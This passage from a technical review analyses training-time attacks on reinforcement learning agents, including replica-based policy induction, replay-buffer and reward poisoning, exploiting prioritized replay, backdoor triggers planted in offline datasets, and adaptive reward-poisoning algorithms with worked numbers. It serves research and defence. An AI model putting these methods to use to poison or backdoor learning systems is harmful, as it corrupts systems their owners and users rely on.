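Behzadan and Munir also did not compare their alterations with random ones of the same size. This matters because Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that small uniform random noise significantly lowered the scores of ordinary trained Atari agents. They hardened their agents against such noise before testing any attack. Some evidence suggests that deliberate alterations do more harm than random ones during training. According to the survey by Behzadan and Munir, Kos and Song found FGSM significantly more damaging than random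 noise to an A3C learner training on Pong, though the attacker in that experiment had access to the learner's parameters.

The experiment provides even less evidence about predictability. The threat model included the attacker's estimate of c, but the paper reports no trials in which that estimate was wrong, the replica stopped updating, or the attacker read the learner's real parameters. Comparing such trials with the full attack would have shown how much the attacker gained from updating the replica as the learner trained.

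The value of c may not matter much to the stored data. At the Atari settings, the learner draws each stored transition about 32 times in all. If c is 10,000, it draws a new transition at most 0.32 times, on average, before the next synchronization, so about 99 per cent of the draws use a later target network than the one the attacker was imitating when choosing the alteration. Keeping the targets fixed between synchronizations therefore helps the attacker predict very few of these updates. An accurate c might still make the replica better at predicting the learner's next action, but no one has measured this for the policy induction attack.

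The evidence also comes from a single game, and the paper does not report repeated runs. DQN runs can differ greatly even without an attacker, as they did in Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone's Breakout experiments. A consistent losing trend in Pong is probably not due to chance alone, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### The objection that actions are not labels

Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) make a more general criticism in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*. They argue that the policy induction attack treats a DQN's actions like the labels in supervised learning and ignores how each action affects later interactions. In their example, an attacker who wants to reduce a learner's total reward lures it into the action with the smaller immediate reward. That action leads to a state with a much higher reward, so the attack helps the learner.

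Behzadan and Munir's attacker obtains π_adv by training a DQN on long-run reward, so the target policy accounts for where each action leads in the game. However, the attacker does not consider how an alteration will change the learner's later behaviour and updates. A policy that loses the most points when the learner always follows it may also be a poor choice if the learner follows it only two times in three.

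Sun and colleagues also tried a version of the attack on learners that train a policy directly. They tested it on CartPole, in which the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, and on LunarLander, with a target policy of always going right. They let the attacker read the learner's parameters, which should have made the attack stronger. The attack still failed to make the learner choose the target action in most cases, even with much larger alterations than their own method needed.

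They attribute the failure to the randomness of these policies. An alteration might raise the probability of the target action to 0.51, but the learner would still do something else 49 per cent of the time. A DQN that is not exploring always takes the action with the highest value. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns a different kind of learner and has little to do with treating actions as labels. The version they tested also used FGSM, while the full attack on Pong used JSMA. Their result limits how widely the attack applies, but it does not show whether their objection holds for DQNs.

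### Building a replica from limited observation

The policy induction attack needs a replica that responds to altered inputs much as the learner does. Researchers have since studied how much an attacker must observe to build one, though nearly always for policies that have finished training. The usual method is imitation learning, in which the attacker trains a network to reproduce the victim's observed actions. A survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), notes that most methods for extending gradient-based attacks to black-box victims work this way. The technique is now routine, and *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an attack based on a replica trained on 5,000 environment steps as a baseline.

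Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, measured the effect of giving the attacker less information. They recorded 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 observations of agents trained on CartPole with DQN and two policy-gradient methods, A2C and PPO2. They trained replicas of the agents to match the recorded actions and satisfy the Q-learning equation, then let each replica practise in its own copy of the environment. Finally, they used the replicas to make FGSM alterations and counted how many changed the original agent's action over a 500-step episode.

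| Original agent | 5,000 observations | 2,500 observations | 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175 | 78 | 3 |
| A2C | 156 | 151 | 22 |
| PPO2 | 174 | 113 | 75 |

For the DQN agent, the number of successful alterations fell from about 35 per cent of steps to less than 1 per cent. The replicas were more robust for choosing when to attack. In another experiment, Behzadan and Hsu assumed that every alteration would produce the intended action and used the replicas to train an attacker that chose which frames to alter. Even with only 1,000 observations, it altered between 6 and 11 frames per episode on average and reduced the agents' scores by 478 to 491 points. A rough replica may therefore be good enough for finding the critical moments but poor at producing alterations that transfer.

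Inkawhich and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker has a copy of the environment. In their snooping attacks, the attacker can intercept and alter the frames, and can observe but not change the agent's actions, its rewards, both or neither. The attacker trains a different stand-in model depending on what it observes. An attacker who sees actions trains a network to predict them, one who sees rewards trains a network to estimate the value of each state, and one who sees only frames trains a network to predict the next frame.

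Inkawhich and colleagues tested alterations made with these stand-ins against DQN and PPO agents on four Atari games, and compared them with alterations made with an agent of the same type trained in the real environment. The imitators worked about as well as that agent in every game. The value estimators generally needed larger alterations to match it, and the frame predictors usually did worse, except in Breakout, where the frame predictor did roughly as well. The researchers attribute this exception to the game's predictability. Each frame determines what an action will lead to, so the next frame reveals what the agent did. An attacker can apparently do without the rewards, and sometimes even the actions, if the frames carry the same information.

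However, each imitator needed 2.5 million training iterations on experience that the finished agent kept supplying in batches of 100,000 examples. Inkawhich and colleagues also found that refining each alteration over several steps worked no better than making it in one step. They suggest that the extra steps fit the alteration too closely to the imitator, which is a risk for any attack that relies on one.

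An attacker may not need to know which algorithm trained the victim. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, trained a classifier to identify the family of algorithms from the agent's sequences of actions, then used a method from that family to imitate the agent. Their copies matched up to 97 per cent of the original's behaviour and made adversarial examples more likely to transfer. The researchers did not try to recover the original's parameters, because many different sets of parameters produce the same outputs.

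More recent work needs fewer recordings. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked controllers trained to avoid unsafe states, using 20 recorded episodes (6,000 transitions) per victim. The attack also used 12,000 steps of interaction with a matching environment, but it never queried the victim while building its models. It caused more safety violations than every competing attack with the same access in 12 of 15 combinations of task and alteration size. In 7 of those 12, it also beat attacks that could use the victim's estimates of reward and safety cost. It aimed to cause violations of any kind, which is easier than making the victim take one particular action.

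All of these victims stayed the same while the attacker studied them, but a learner in training keeps changing. Because of policy churn, by the time an imitator has collected 5,000 recordings, many of the recorded actions may no longer reflect what the learner would do. The replica in the policy induction attack avoids part of this problem because it learns from transitions by Q-learning instead of copying actions, and a transition remains a valid record of how the game works after the policy has changed. However, the replica learns to value actions in the game generally, so it need not share the learner's current mistakes, which determine how the learner responds to an altered frame.

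Sun and colleagues provide one of the few tests of a replica during training. In the black-box version of their attack, the attacker kept a separate copy of the policy and updated it with the learner's algorithm on the same observations the learner received, including the altered ones. The attack still reduced the learner's reward, though by less than when the attacker could read the learner's parameters. The attacker knew the learner's algorithm and saw everything it trained on, so a replica built from partial observations would probably have been less useful.

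## How experience replay spreads poisoned data and lets a learner recover

Because a DQN samples its training batches at random, an attacker can't predict when it will train on an altered transition, but can be fairly sure that it eventually will. Replay delays the use of poisoned data and spreads it over many updates, but very little of the data goes unused.

### How often a learner uses a poisoned transition

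The 2013 DQN trained after every step, which gave each transition about 32 uses. The 2015 version, whose settings many later experiments keep, trains only once every four steps. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, call the number of updates per step the replay ratio, which is 0.25 here. With batches of 32, the learner makes 32 × 0.25 = 8 draws per step. A transition stays in a full buffer of a million for a million steps and has a one-in-a-million chance at each uniform draw, so the learner uses it eight times on average. If N is the buffer's capacity, the chance that the learner never uses it is

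(1 − 1/N)⁸ᴺ ≈ e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,000. About 95 per cent of transitions get between 3 and 13 uses.

The timing is far less certain. A transition waits 125,000 steps on average for its first use, and the chance that it is used within the first 10,000 steps is only about 8 per cent. An attacker who alters a single transition therefore knows almost nothing about which update it will affect. The total number of uses is easier to predict when the attacker alters many transitions. For 100 of them, the expected total is about 800, with a standard deviation of only 28.

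The buffer's capacity doesn't affect the average number of times each transition is used. A buffer of 100,000 transitions also gives each one eight uses on average, but within 100,000 steps. To reduce the number of uses, a designer has to shrink the batches or lower the replay ratio. Fedus and colleagues tried a ratio of 0.025 with Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, and its median score across 14 Atari games rose by 16.9 per cent. Under uniform sampling, that ratio would leave about 45 per cent of transitions unused. However, the learner must collect ten times as much experience for the same number of updates.

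Poisoned data also has more effect if it arrives early. While the buffer is filling up, the learner has fewer transitions to sample from, so it uses each one more often. If a transition enters a million-transition buffer at step 100,000, when the buffer is a tenth full, the learner will use it about 19 times.

Some sampling methods remove even the small chance that the learner misses a poisoned transition. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (Fujita, 2025) proposes shuffling the buffer's positions and going through all of them before shuffling again. At the Atari settings, one pass takes 125,000 steps, so the learner uses every transition seven, eight or nine times. A DQN with this method had a higher average score in nine of ten Atari games, although the difference was statistically significant in only two. Designers might adopt the method for the higher scores, but it would also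 guarantee that the learner uses every poisoned transition.

### The poisoned share of the buffer

Suppose a buffer holds 50,000 clean transitions when an attacker starts to alter 40 per cent of new observations. Each new transition replaces the oldest one. A transition contains two observations, s and s′, so if the attacker chooses observations independently, 1 − 0.6² = 64 per cent of new transitions will contain at least one altered observation.

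| Steps since the attack began | Share of stored observations altered | Share of transitions with an altered observation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8% | 13% |
| 25,000 | 20% | 32% |
| 50,000 | 40% | 64% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 64% |

If the attacker stops after 50,000 steps, both shares fall as fast as they rose and reach zero at step 100,000. A learner without replay would face the full 40 per cent immediately and would return to clean data as soon as the attack stopped. Replay therefore reduces exposure early in an attack but prolongs it after the attack stops. With the Atari buffer, the learner may still be training on an altered transition 250,000 updates after recording it.

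An attacker can work out these shares from the size of the buffer and the number of alterations, without knowing any of the learner's parameters. Predicting what the learner will do with the altered data is harder.

### When learners recover

In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir trained DQNs on Pong and Breakout until the agents played at or near their best, then altered each new observation with a fixed probability. The attacker could read the network's weights and used untargeted FGSM.

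When the attacker altered 20 or 40 per cent of observations, the score fell almost steadily to a low point and then climbed back. At 80 and 100 per cent, the score did not recover before the experiment ended. The pattern was the same in both games and with both exploration methods, although one method limited the fall better and the other recovered sooner.

Behzadan and Munir also tested the policies on unaltered frames, which they had not done in their policy induction experiment. The policies that had recovered played almost as well as the original, while those trained at 80 and 100 per cent did much worse. Heavy interference had therefore damaged the policy itself, and the damage remained after the attack ended. The recovered policies also withstood a test-time attack on every frame better than policies trained without interference.

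Behzadan and Munir suggest that the turning point comes when the buffer holds a critical mass of altered transitions, enough for random batches to represent the attack, which the learner needs in order to adapt. This fits the fall and rise at 20 and 40 per cent, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Altered observations accumulate twice as fast at 80 per cent as at 40, so learners at 80 per cent should have reached the critical mass sooner, but they did not recover at all.

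The missing factor may be how well the learner plays. When most frames are misleading, the learner rarely plays well, so its buffer contains mostly losing play. The attacker also computes each alteration from the current weights, so the attack changes as the learner adapts. The experiments do not separate these effects. They also provide little evidence about learners attacked from the start of training, which have no clean experience to learn from.

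Behzadan and Munir took the idea of altering only some observations from *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017). Kos and Song attacked an A3C agent that had already learned to play Pong, although Behzadan and Munir's 2018 survey lists the work under training-time attacks. Their finding that FGSM does more harm than random noise therefore also concerns a trained policy. Altering every tenth frame, about 125 per episode, had little effect. Altering about 120 frames per episode did far more damage when the attacker picked moments at which the agent expected a high reward.

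In a separate test, Kos and Song altered every frame while their A3C agent continued training, and the agent returned to good performance. A3C has no replay buffer, so the two studies are not directly comparable, but the result shows that a learner can adapt to an attack on every frame. The DQNs' failure at 80 and 100 per cent may be due to the algorithm, the strength of the alterations or the length of the run.

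### Whether recovery stops at one half

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, tried to derive the attack probability at which recovery fails. They start from the expected error in the learner's estimate V(s) of the value of a state. If T is the training target from an unaltered transition and T* the target from an altered one, their formula is

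E[error] = pₐ T* + (pₛ − pₐ) T − V(s).

Here pₛ is the probability of drawing any transition that starts in s, and pₐ is the probability of drawing an altered one. Altered transitions bias the estimate, and Behzadan and Hsu argue that this bias shrinks only if the probability of drawing unaltered ones keeps rising. Assuming uniform sampling and an attacker whose attacks always cause some wrong action, they reduce this requirement to an attack probability below one half.

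The derivation does not establish that threshold. The weights on the two targets add up to pₛ, which is tiny in a large buffer, but the formula subtracts all of V(s). A consistent version would consider only the transitions that start in s. If a share q of those are altered, the bias is q(T* − T), which grows in proportion to q and has no threshold at one half.

Recovery also does not require unaltered transitions to become more common or to be in the majority. When a constant attack starts on a clean buffer, their share falls and then levels off, even at the attack rates from which learners recovered. At an attack probability of 40 per cent, about 64 per cent of transitions contain an altered observation.

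The share of altered data needed to reverse a learner's preference depends on the task. Suppose the better action has a target of 1.0, altered transitions reduce this to 0, and the other action is worth 0.6. If a fraction q of the sampled transitions for the better action are altered, a learner that minimises squared error settles on the average target, 1 − q. It switches to the worse action once q exceeds 40 per cent. If the other action is worth 0.9, anything above 10 per cent is enough.

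One half would be a natural threshold for a learner that minimises absolute error, because its estimates settle at the median target. The 2015 DQN uses absolute error for errors larger than 1, so this threshold might hold approximately when alterations shift the targets by much more than 1. Behzadan and Hsu do not make this argument.

They tested the condition on CartPole at attack probabilities of 20, 40, 80 and 100 per cent, again starting after the learner had converged. The learner recovered quickly at 20 and 40 per cent but did not recover during the run at 80 or 100 per cent. These results are consistent with a threshold of one half, but also with any other value between 40 and 80 per cent. The settings they list also include prioritized replay, whereas the analysis assumes uniform sampling.

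In the runs that failed, at 80 and 100 per cent, the score peaked early in the attack, which Behzadan and Hsu attribute to clean transitions left in the buffer. The benefit disappeared about 50,000 steps after the attack began, when the learner had overwritten all 50,000 stored transitions. The buffer discards its oldest transitions first, however the learner samples them, so an attacker who knows the buffer's size can predict when the last clean data will be gone.

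### Tampering with the sampled batch

Changes to the replay buffer affect training only when the learner randomly draws the altered data, and the attacker can't predict when that will happen. An attacker has more control if they can alter a batch after the learner draws it, because they then know which data the next update will use.

Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, tested such an attack on an emulated network of 32 computers. The learner had to isolate infected machines while keeping a critical server safe and as many others as possible connected to it. It was a double DQN, which chooses the best next action with the main network and values that action with the target network. It also used prioritized replay. The attacker could reverse the sign of some rewards, and chose them as follows:

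1. After the learner draws a batch, the attacker computes how the loss L responds to each reward r, written ∂L/∂r.
2. The attacker rules out transitions for which r and ∂L/∂r have the same sign, because reversing those rewards would tend to lower the loss.
3. Among the rest, the attacker reverses the reward with the largest derivative.

For a squared loss, the derivative is twice the temporal-difference error δ, which is a transition's target minus the learner's current estimate. If the reward r is 0.5 and δ is −0.8, reversing the reward's sign changes δ to −1.8 and raises the squared error from 0.64 to 3.24. Han and colleagues let the attacker alter one to five transitions per batch, and no more than 5 per cent of the total.

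The attack raised the loss, but the learner still found the best actions, sometimes after a significant delay. One reason may be that a large loss does not necessarily change which action looks best. If an attacker flipped the sign of 5 per cent of rewards at random, the average reward would be 0.95r − 0.05r = 0.9r. Multiplying every reward by 0.9 leaves the best policy unchanged, and random flips would make the learner prefer bad actions only if they affected more than half of the rewards. This attacker did not choose rewards at random, but it did not focus on any particular action either, so the effects may have partly cancelled out. The printed algorithm also changes rewards only in the sampled batch, not in the buffer, so the learner could later train on the true ones.

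Falsifying observations did much more harm. When the attacker misreported the condition of two computers at every step, the average number of computers the learner preserved fell from 21 to 3.3. This attacker could alter every transition, however, so the comparison is uneven. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) also reports that reversing or otherwise changing about 5 per cent of rewards was less effective than altering observations to make the best action less likely, but gives no figures for this preliminary test.

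The reward attacker knew exactly which data the next update would use and could calculate the effect on its loss, but it still only delayed learning. Like the greedy attacker in Zhang, Zhu and Lessard's clustering experiment, it did not plan beyond the next update.

### Prioritized replay as an opening for attackers

Under uniform sampling, an attacker cannot influence how often the learner uses a given transition. Prioritized replay makes this possible because it favours transitions with large temporal-difference errors. In the version that *Prioritized Experience Replay* calls proportional, the probability of drawing transition i is

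P(i) = pᵢᵅ / Σₖ pₖᵅ, with pᵢ = |δᵢ| + a small constant,

where δᵢ is the error from the last time the learner replayed the transition. The exponent α, which was 0.6 in the Atari experiments, controls how strongly the method favours large errors.

If altered transitions make up 40 per cent of the buffer and have errors ten times as large as the others, each is about four times (10⁰·⁶) as likely to be drawn as an unaltered one, and together they account for about 73 per cent of draws.

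The method partly corrects for this by multiplying each update by a weight proportional to (1 / (N P(i)))ᵝ, so frequently drawn transitions count for less each time. The exponent β rises from 0.4 to 1 during training. In the example, altered transitions carry about 60 per cent of the total weight when β is 0.4 and 40 per cent when it reaches 1, so the attacker gains most from prioritization early in training.

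Prioritization also makes it easier to predict when the learner will use a poisoned transition. A new transition enters the buffer with the highest priority so far, so the learner is more likely to draw it early. If the learner is four times as likely to draw it as the average transition, the expected wait at the Atari settings falls from 125,000 steps to about 31,000. After the first use, its priority depends on the learner's error, so an attacker needs to know the learner's estimates to predict how often the learner will draw it again. A subtly altered transition that agrees with those estimates gets a low priority, and the learner may rarely replay it.

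It is unclear how much this helps in practice. Behzadan and Hsu attacked learners that used prioritized replay, as did Han and colleagues, but neither group compared these learners with ones that sampled uniformly. Han and colleagues left the question for future work.

### Choosing influential samples in a fixed data set

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner trains on a fixed set of recorded transitions, so it cannot recover by collecting new experience to overwrite the poisoned data. The attacker can also see all the transitions before choosing which to alter.

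*CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses temporal-difference errors to choose which transitions to poison. The attacker trains a stand-in Q-network on the clean data, ranks the transitions by the network's errors and rewrites the top 5 per cent. Each rewritten transition combines a trigger in the observation with a poor action and a high reward, which plants a backdoor. The attacker needs no access to the learner's training and does not forecast individual updates.

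To measure how much the ranking helped, Zhao and colleagues compared it with rewriting a random 5 per cent. The victims were simulated robots trained with CQL, an offline algorithm that discourages actions unlike those in the data. The table gives the reward each robot earned with the trigger present, first for random selection and then for selection by error. Lower rewards mean a more effective attack.

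| Robot | Trigger every 10 steps | Every 20 steps | Every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,972 → 452 | 3,290 → 3,166 | 3,358 → 3,176 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,310 → 2,873 | 4,019 → 3,669 | 4,436 → 4,266 |
| Hopper | 1,031 → 33 | 1,711 → 1,377 | 1,967 → 1,930 |

Selecting transitions by error made a large difference for Walker2d and Hopper when the trigger appeared every 10 steps, but lowered the reward by only 2 to 5 per cent when it appeared every 50 steps. Rewriting the highest-ranked transitions also did not always do the most damage. For Hopper with a trigger every 20 steps, rewriting those ranked between the top 5 and 10 per cent reduced the reward to 810, compared with 1,377 for the top 5 per cent.

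Zhao and colleagues argue that transitions with large errors have the most influence on training. But the attacker replaces the action and reward and changes part of the observation, so the original error no longer describes the transition the learner trains on. Large errors may instead mark states where a bad action is especially harmful, such as when a robot is close to falling. The comparison shows that the choice of transitions can matter a great deal, but not that their influence on updates is the reason.

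## What an attacker gains by watching the learner: adaptive reward poisoning

In their 2020 paper on adaptive reward poisoning, Zhang and colleagues compared adaptive and non-adaptive attacks on table-based Q-learning without replay. On a chain of five states, their adaptive attack made the learner adopt the target policy within tens of steps, while a non-adaptive attack, which followed a fixed rule, took thousands. This advantage disappeared when the attacker could make only small changes to the rewards.

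### The attacker's objective

At each step, the attacker sees the learner's table Qₜ, its state and action, the next state and the true reward rₜ, then replaces the reward with rₜ + δₜ. The only limit is that the size of each change δₜ may not exceed a bound Δ. The attacker also knows how the environment works and the learner's setup, including its starting table, step size and exploration rate.

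The attacker chooses some target states and specifies one or more acceptable actions in each. The cost of an attack is the expected number of steps on which the learner does not yet have the target policy:

J = E [ Σₜ 1(Qₜ ∉ Q†) ],

where Q† is the set of tables in which an acceptable action has the highest value in every target state. The term inside the sum is 1 if the current table is outside that set and 0 otherwise. An attack is feasible if J is finite over an endless run, so the learner must eventually adopt the target policy and keep it.

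This cost measures only time. Changing every reward by the full Δ adds no more to the cost per step than making a few tiny changes, so a low cost does not mean that the attack is hard to notice.

### How far bounded changes can move the estimates

Zhang and colleagues first prove a limit on what any attacker can do, adaptive or not. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its step size at a suitable rate, its estimates end up in the range

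Q*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Qₜ(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ),

where Q* holds the true optimal values.

The upper limit comes from comparing the real learner with a second one that starts with the same table and goes through the same states and actions, but receives the true reward plus Δ at every step. At each update, the second learner's reward and its estimates for the next state are at least as high as the real learner's, so its new estimate is too. Its rewards follow a fixed rule, so the usual convergence proof for Q-learning applies to it. The extra Δ at every step adds Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Δ/(1 − γ) to each value it converges to, which gives the upper limit. Subtracting Δ at every step gives the lower one. The argument shows only that the real learner's estimates come arbitrarily close to this range, but that is enough for the results that follow.

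With γ = 0.9, an attacker can therefore raise one action's estimate by at most 10Δ and lower another's by the same amount. If the true values are more than 20Δ apart, the attacker cannot permanently reverse their order. Zhang and colleagues derive two safety thresholds from this limit and add two thresholds above which particular attacks work.

| Size of Δ | Consequence | Threshold on the five-state chain |
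|---|---|---|
| Below Δ₁ | The learner ends up with the best policy, whatever the attacker does | 0.0069 |
| Below Δ₂ | The attacker cannot make the target policy permanent, but the learner may not settle on the best one | 0.0069 |
| Above Δ₃ | A non-adaptive attack works | 0.132 |
| Above Δ₄ | The fast adaptive attack works without having to cut back any of its changes | 1 |

The chain is a row of five states with a goal at the right-hand end. Every move gives a reward of -0.1 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the best policy always moves right. The attacker wants the learner to move right in every state except the leftmost, where it should move left and bump into the wall.

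With γ = 0.9, moving right from the leftmost state is worth about 0.385. Bumping into the wall once and then heading for the goal is worth about 0.247. The threshold Δ₂ is (1 − γ)/2 times the largest gap the attacker has to reverse, here 0.05 × 0.139, or about 0.0069. Δ₁ uses the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state, which is also the gap in the leftmost state, so the two thresholds are equal.

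The attack behind Δ₃ starts from the table of action values that the attacker wants the learner to learn. In each target state, it raises the true values of the wanted actions by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowers those of the others by the same amount. The Bellman equation then gives the rewards that would produce this table, none of which differs from the true reward by more than Δ. The attacker gives the learner these rewards throughout training, without needing to see its estimates. The wanted actions have higher values than the others if Δ exceeds (1 + γ)/2 times the largest gap, which on the chain is 0.95 × 0.139, or about 0.132.

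Δ₃ is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times Δ₂ whenever there is a gap to reverse. That factor is 19 at γ = 0.9 and 199 at γ = 0.99, so the theory leaves a wide range of bounds undecided. Zhang and colleagues point out that a non-adaptive attack published by Huang and Zhu in 2019 works at a smaller bound than Δ₃, so part of that range is certainly open to attack.

A designer could also use the safety thresholds to make a task harder to attack, by choosing rewards that put a wide gap between good and bad actions. But the designer can't calculate the thresholds without knowing the optimal values that the learner is supposed to find.

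### One step of the fast adaptive attack

The fast adaptive attack forecasts the next update and adds just enough reward to change its outcome. Suppose the learner has taken the wanted action in some state, where the unwanted action has an estimate of 0.5. Without interference, the update would leave the wanted action at 0.2. The attacker wants it to finish ahead by a margin of 0.1, and the learner's step size is 0.9, so the attacker adds

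δ = (0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.44

to the reward. The new estimate is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.44, or about 0.6, and the learner now prefers the wanted action.

If the learner takes an unwanted action instead, the attacker lowers the reward enough to bring that action's estimated value below that of the best wanted action. The printed formula for this case appears to have a sign error. It adds the margin instead of subtracting it, which would leave the unwanted action 0.1 ahead. The paper's appendix describes the correct version. If the update would leave the actions in the right order without interference, the attacker doesn't change the reward.

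Without exploration, this procedure needs at most one visit to a state for each action other than the one the attacker wants. With exploration at rate ε, the expected number of visits is at most |A|/(1 − ε), where |A| is the number of actions. For two actions and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 2.2 visits.

A tight bound on changes to the reward slows the attack. If Δ were 0.2 in the example, the attacker would have to cut the change from 0.44 to 0.2. The value of the wanted action would then reach only 0.38, and the learner would still prefer the other one.

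The step size matters just as much, because the attacker divides by it to work out how much to change the reward. At 0.9, each update replaces nearly all of the old estimate, so one altered reward can reverse a preference. With a step size of 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, the attacker would have to add 4 to the reward. Zhang and colleagues used 0.9 in all their experiments on table-based learners, which makes the adaptive attack look faster than it would be against a learner that changes its estimates gradually.

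### Leading the learner to each target state

Rewarding wanted actions and penalising the rest does not work by itself, because the learner may never visit some of the target states. On the chain, an attacker who immediately teaches the learner to move right drives it away from the leftmost state, where the attacker wants it to learn to move left. Without exploration, the learner would never reach that state and the attack would fail.

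The fast adaptive attack therefore deals with one target state at a time:

1. The attacker ranks the target states by their distance from the start, with the farthest first.
2. For the state at the top of the list, the attacker works out the quickest route there from every other state.
3. The attacker uses altered rewards to teach the learner this route, and then to teach it the wanted action once it arrives.
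4. The attacker moves to the next target state and teaches a route to it, without changing the actions already taught in earlier target states.
5. Once every target state has the right action, the attacker alters rewards only when an update would otherwise undo one of them.

On the chain, the attacker first teaches the learner to move left in every state. Once the learner reaches the leftmost state, at the wall, the attacker makes sure it prefers moving left there, then works back towards the goal, teaching it to move right in each of the other states. The order matters because if the attacker first taught the learner to move right in the state next to the leftmost one, the learner would turn back before reaching the leftmost state.

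The attacker needs a map of the environment to plan these routes, and needs to know which action the learner currently prefers in each target state to decide when to move on. A fixed rule cannot carry out this attack because it gives the same reward for a given move throughout training, whereas the attacker rewards moves to the left early on and penalises them later.

### Comparing the attacks at the same bound

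In the paper's five-state chain experiment, with runs of 100,000 steps, the average cost was 9,430 steps for the hand-built non-adaptive attack at Δ = 0.2 and 30.4 steps for the fast adaptive attack at Δ = 1. These two numbers do not isolate the benefit of watching the learner, because the adaptive attacker could also change rewards by five times as much, enough to turn the usual reward of −0.1 into 0.9.

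Most of the 9,430 steps were probably spent waiting for the learner to reach the leftmost state. According to the paper's analysis of the chain, the learner starts next to the goal and, once it has learned to move right, moves left only by accident, on 5 per cent of steps when ε = 0.1. To reach the leftmost state, it must make three more moves to the left than to the right, and it starts again each time it reaches the goal. This takes about 8,000 steps on average, and each additional state makes the wait roughly 19 times as long.

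Comparisons at the same bound are more informative. Zhang and colleagues tested chains of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states at Δ = 2. The number of steps their best non-adaptive attack needed, found by computer search, grew exponentially with the length of the chain, while the number for the fast adaptive attack grew linearly.

On the five-state chain, raising the bound Δ from 0.1 to 1 sped up the non-adaptive attacks only slightly, and they remained slow. The best adaptive attack took 13 steps at Δ = 1, but it slowed rapidly as the bound shrank, and at Δ = 0.1 it was no better than the non-adaptive attacks. Seeing the learner's whole table therefore helps little if the attacker's changes are too small to redirect the learner.

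All the attacks had costs far below 100,000 steps, even with bounds below their thresholds. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the feasibility thresholds are not tight. However, a finite run cannot show that an attack would succeed permanently. The constant step size of 0.9 also violates a condition of the proofs. That should not matter on the chain, where each move always has the same result and the estimates settle without averaging, but it could in a random environment.

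The paper's theorems support a weaker conclusion than its experiments do. They guarantee that the fast adaptive attack takes polynomial time on grid-like tasks if the number of target states grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states. On the chain, every state except the goal is a target, so this guarantee does not cover the linear growth measured in the experiments. The general bound on the number of steps the attack needs is also very loose. With two actions, ε = 0.1 and four target states, the bound is more than 355,000 steps, compared with 30.4 in the experiment.

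The theorems also do not show that every non-adaptive attack must take exponential time. They give an exponential upper bound for one such attack, and the paper's analysis of the chain explains why that attack is slow there. The wider claim depends on a computer search that found no faster one, and it applies to rules that depend only on the state, the action and the next state. An attacker who switched between two fixed rules partway through training could lead the learner to the wall and then teach it to go back, without seeing the learner's estimates. Zhang and colleagues did not test such an attack, so their comparison does not separate the benefit of seeing the estimates from the benefit of changing the rewards over time.

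### Training a second learner to attack the first

The fast adaptive attack is easy to analyse but not necessarily the best available. To look for better ones, Zhang and colleagues treated the attack as a reinforcement learning problem of its own, in which the victim is part of the environment:

| Part of the problem | For the victim | For the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| State | Its position in the task | The victim's latest transition and its whole Q-table |
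| Action | A move | A change δ to the reward, between −Δ and Δ |
| What happens next | The environment moves to a new state | The victim updates its table, then makes its next move |
| Aim | To collect reward | To bring the table closer to the target set |

The idea comes from control theory, where an engineer steers a system whose response to each input is known. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) describes any learner that updates step by step in these terms, with the update rule as the system and each training example as the input. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard's planning attacker, which moved the centres of two clusters, solved a problem of the same form. A helpful teacher faces the same kind of problem. In *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020) work out the fewest samples a teacher needs to guide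 a Q-learner through rewards.

An attacker rewarded only for complete success would get almost no guidance while learning. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave their attacker a graded penalty, which adds up how far the best unwanted action is ahead of the best wanted one in each target state, plus a small margin. They trained it with TD3, a deep reinforcement learning method for actions that can take any value in a range.

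TD3 did poorly by itself. In four experiments, on chains of 6 and 12 states and on a 10-by-10 grid with two different target policies, it never achieved all the target actions. The researchers suggest that it rarely encountered the less accessible target states, so it learned to handle only those the victim visited often. It did much better when it started from the fast adaptive attack and learned a correction to each of that attack's reward changes.

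The results on the grid depended on the order in which the attacker visited the target states. Both target policies form a path, so a learner at the start of the path passes through every target state by following the actions it has just learned. On the shorter path, the farthest target state was also the start, and the fast adaptive attack did nearly as well as the best attack TD3 could find. On the longer path, the farthest state was in the middle, and the fast adaptive attack took about 1,000 steps to impose the policy, compared with about 500 for the version refined by TD3. This test did not include a non-adaptive attack, so it shows the value of planning but not of seeing the learner's table.

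The attacker also needs a lot of practice. Zhang and colleagues trained TD3 for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or five million simulated steps, to prepare an attack that may take only 13 steps. A real attacker would need a simulator that reproduces both the environment and the victim's learning.

### Adaptive attacks on deep Q-networks

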